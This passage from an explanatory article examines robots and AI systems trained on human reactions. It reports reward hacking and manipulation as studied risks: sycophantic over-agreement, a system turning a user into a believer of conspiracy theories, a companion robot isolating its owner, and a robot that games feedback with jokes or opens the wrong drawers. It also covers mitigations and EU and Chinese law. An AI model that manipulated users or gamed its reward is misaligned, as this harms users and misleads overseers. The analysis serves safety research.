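Since several things changed at once, this case can't show how much the ratings contributed. Later research hasn't settled how much training on approval contributes to over-agreement in general. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. It also cites a study that found over-agreement in models before any training on human feedback, although someone else could not reproduce this with OpenAI's models. Training on approval can therefore make a model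 more agreeable, but it may not be the only cause.

### When the person's preferences change

All of these examples assume that people know what they want and keep wanting it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when the system itself can change a person's preferences. They extend the Markov decision process to

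⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩,

where θ is the person's current state of mind and Θ is the set of possible ones. Each state of mind has its own reward function R_θ, and the robot's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world.

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Doing nothing scores 0. Suppose the system shows him five:

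| Whose judgement counts | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 |
| Bob's at the end | 5 × 100 = 500 |
| Bob's at the start | 5 × (−100) = −500 |

Under the first two rules, the system converts Bob, and he is satisfied with the result. The third rule protects him, but it would also keep someone who already believed from ever changing his mind.

A companion robot could face the same choice with an owner who often goes out. If it discourages her from going out, she may be annoyed at first, but after some months she may see her friends less, enjoy the robot more and give it high ratings. Better detection of her reactions would not help, because they would be sincere and the robot could already read them perfectly. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that ongoing relationships make this kind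 of influence stronger, and note that researchers have done surprisingly little to measure it.

Having the system plan fewer steps ahead only partly solves the problem. If each step is scored by Bob's judgement at that moment, converting him benefits the system only from the third step, so a system that plans two steps ahead has no reason to do it. But a short-sighted system also ignores delayed harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets attention now and loses trust later. A robot that counts only the next laugh, as Reeti does, has no reason to plan a change in someone's character, but it may wear out their patience.

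Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts. All of them either allowed harmful influence or were so cautious that the system could hardly do anything. One of the cautious rules allows a plan only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system, which in Bob's case means the system does nothing. The rule also blocks some good influence, since a patient who hates exercise today might be glad next year that a robot had changed their mind.

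### People who fake their reactions

People can also influence the robot by faking their reactions. Cui and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that tries to move through busy corridors without disturbing people.

There is nothing wrong with a patient exaggerating a frown to keep the gripper further away, because the frown is then explicit feedback about what the patient wants. Faking does harm when other people depend on the same robot. For example, a staff member who dislikes the robot could scowl whenever it enters their corridor, until it learns to take a longer route and medicines arrive late.

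Suppose the robot averages discomfort scores from ten people. Nine score 0.1 and one fakes a score of 1. The average is 0.19, nearly double the true figure, while the median stays at 0.1. But the median would also stay at 0.1 if that one person were really terrified. A safer robot would keep its distance from anyone who looks frightened, but require evidence from several people before changing its route for everyone.

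Some people may want the robot to behave badly. Williams and colleagues note that users can give feedback strategically to encourage harmful behaviour, and that a system that adapts to each user might then show that behaviour only to those users.

### Companion robots in 2026

Companies are now selling or announcing robots whose main purpose is an emotional relationship. Jungco reported in July 2026, in *UBTech Launches U1 Humanoid Robot for Companionship in China*, that UBTech had launched lifelike humanoids for the home with "emotional AI". That phrase could describe a robot that detects a mood and selects a suitable reply without learning, or one that trains on its owner's reactions.

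In May 2026, Colin Angle, the former head of the robot vacuum company iRobot, unveiled a prototype of the Familiar, a furry four-legged robot. Sales should begin in 2027. According to Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, it learns the routines, feelings and moods of the people it lives with. It might nuzzle someone who is stressed, or nudge someone who has been staring at a phone for too long. Co-founder Ira Renfrew told Banino that the company has no business model that profits from the time people spend with the robot. Renfrew's measure of success is whether the robot leaves you "more connected to your life, not more attached to the machine".

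That is a better goal than engagement, but we can't tell from these statements what reward, if any, the robot trains on. Suppose its owner finds the nudges irritating and enjoys the nuzzling. A robot that learned from immediate reactions would stop nudging, even if the nudges were getting its owner out of the house. To pursue Renfrew's goal, it would need some measure of the owner's life away from the robot. Buyers and regulators would need to know which reactions the robot records, whether they affect its training, and whether one owner's data changes other people's robots.

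### Technical limits

The simplest change is to treat reactions as evidence of what the person wants instead of as the reward, which removes the robot's incentive to make people smile. But the robot may still influence people to learn about them. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where their actions reveal more about their goals. Treating reactions as evidence also doesn't settle Bob's case, because the robot still has to decide which version of Bob's wishes to satisfy.

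An engineer can instead cap the reward for people's reactions. Suppose a careful handover gets a smile worth 0.6, and a clumsy one with a joke gets a smile worth 0.8. With a cap of 0.6, the robot gains nothing from the bigger smile. But the two handovers now score the same, so if the clumsy one is faster, a small reward for speed will lead the robot to choose it. A cap limits how far the robot will go to please people, but it doesn't make the robot prefer the action that serves them better.

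For Lindsey, subtracting 0.5 from every engagement score would help more. Each action with a bored visitor would then lower the robot's total score by a third of a point on average, so the robot could no longer gain by prolonging a dull tour. However, it might cut tours short for visitors whose faces show little expression.

Asking people later whether they approve helps detect harm that shows up late, such as advice that turns out badly. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But Bob also approves at the end, so later approval isn't enough on its own. It is better evidence when the robot had little chance to change the person's standards in the meantime.

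Independent checks are the most useful of these limits, as long as the robot isn't also trained on them. For a handover, someone could ask people about their comfort when the robot isn't there. For a companion robot, a researcher could track how often owners see their friends. Luo and colleagues show that some checks can be done before training. They sorted the untrained robot's attempts by outcome and looked for unwanted outcomes that scored well above the attempts they could replace. In a block-stacking task, this correctly predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, the robot stacked the wrong block in 20% of attempts before training and 69% after.

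They also fixed the drawer reward. Before Robometer scored a video, a program redrew it with the other drawers in their original positions, so the robot got no reward for opening them. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures were then 10.8%, close to the level before training. There is no obvious way to do the same for a smile, because nobody can redraw the person's face as it would have looked without the joke. An engineer could compare reactions to careful and clumsy handovers when the robot tells no jokes, but would first have to suspect that the jokes were affecting the reactions.

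Checks can also miss manipulation that affects only a small group of users. If a robot manipulates 2% of its users, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes a sample of 149, so it makes sense to check users who are lonely, very young or unwell specifically.

### The law in December 2026

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers emotions read from biometric data such as faces and voices. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions under the Act. Detecting an obvious gesture or smile is also allowed, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A factory robot is therefore allowed to stop when a worker raises a hand, but it generally can't estimate whether the worker is annoyed. Selling schools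 a robot like Tega, which estimates how positive a child feels, would probably break the ban. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt.

Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally legal, but since August 2026 organisations that use it have had to tell the people exposed to it. Makers must also ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act exempts private users from the duty to announce emotion recognition, so it doesn't require a companion robot's owner to warn guests. Rules on consent come mainly from data protection law. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could record people without consent and use the method to infer their views from their reactions to political messages, then make the messages more persuasive.

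The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only to practices that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The European Commission recognises in its February 2025 guidelines that a system can learn to manipulate people by gaming their feedback, even if nobody intended it to. A robot that covers up clumsy handovers with jokes would cause far less harm than the bans require. One that gradually drew a lonely person away from their friends might cause enough, but it would be difficult to prove that the robot was responsible.

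China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are aimed directly at AI companions. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, which probably includes many talking companion robots. Providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. They must also respond when a user appears to be in crisis. This requires monitoring the user's emotional state, which EU law restricts in schools and workplaces.
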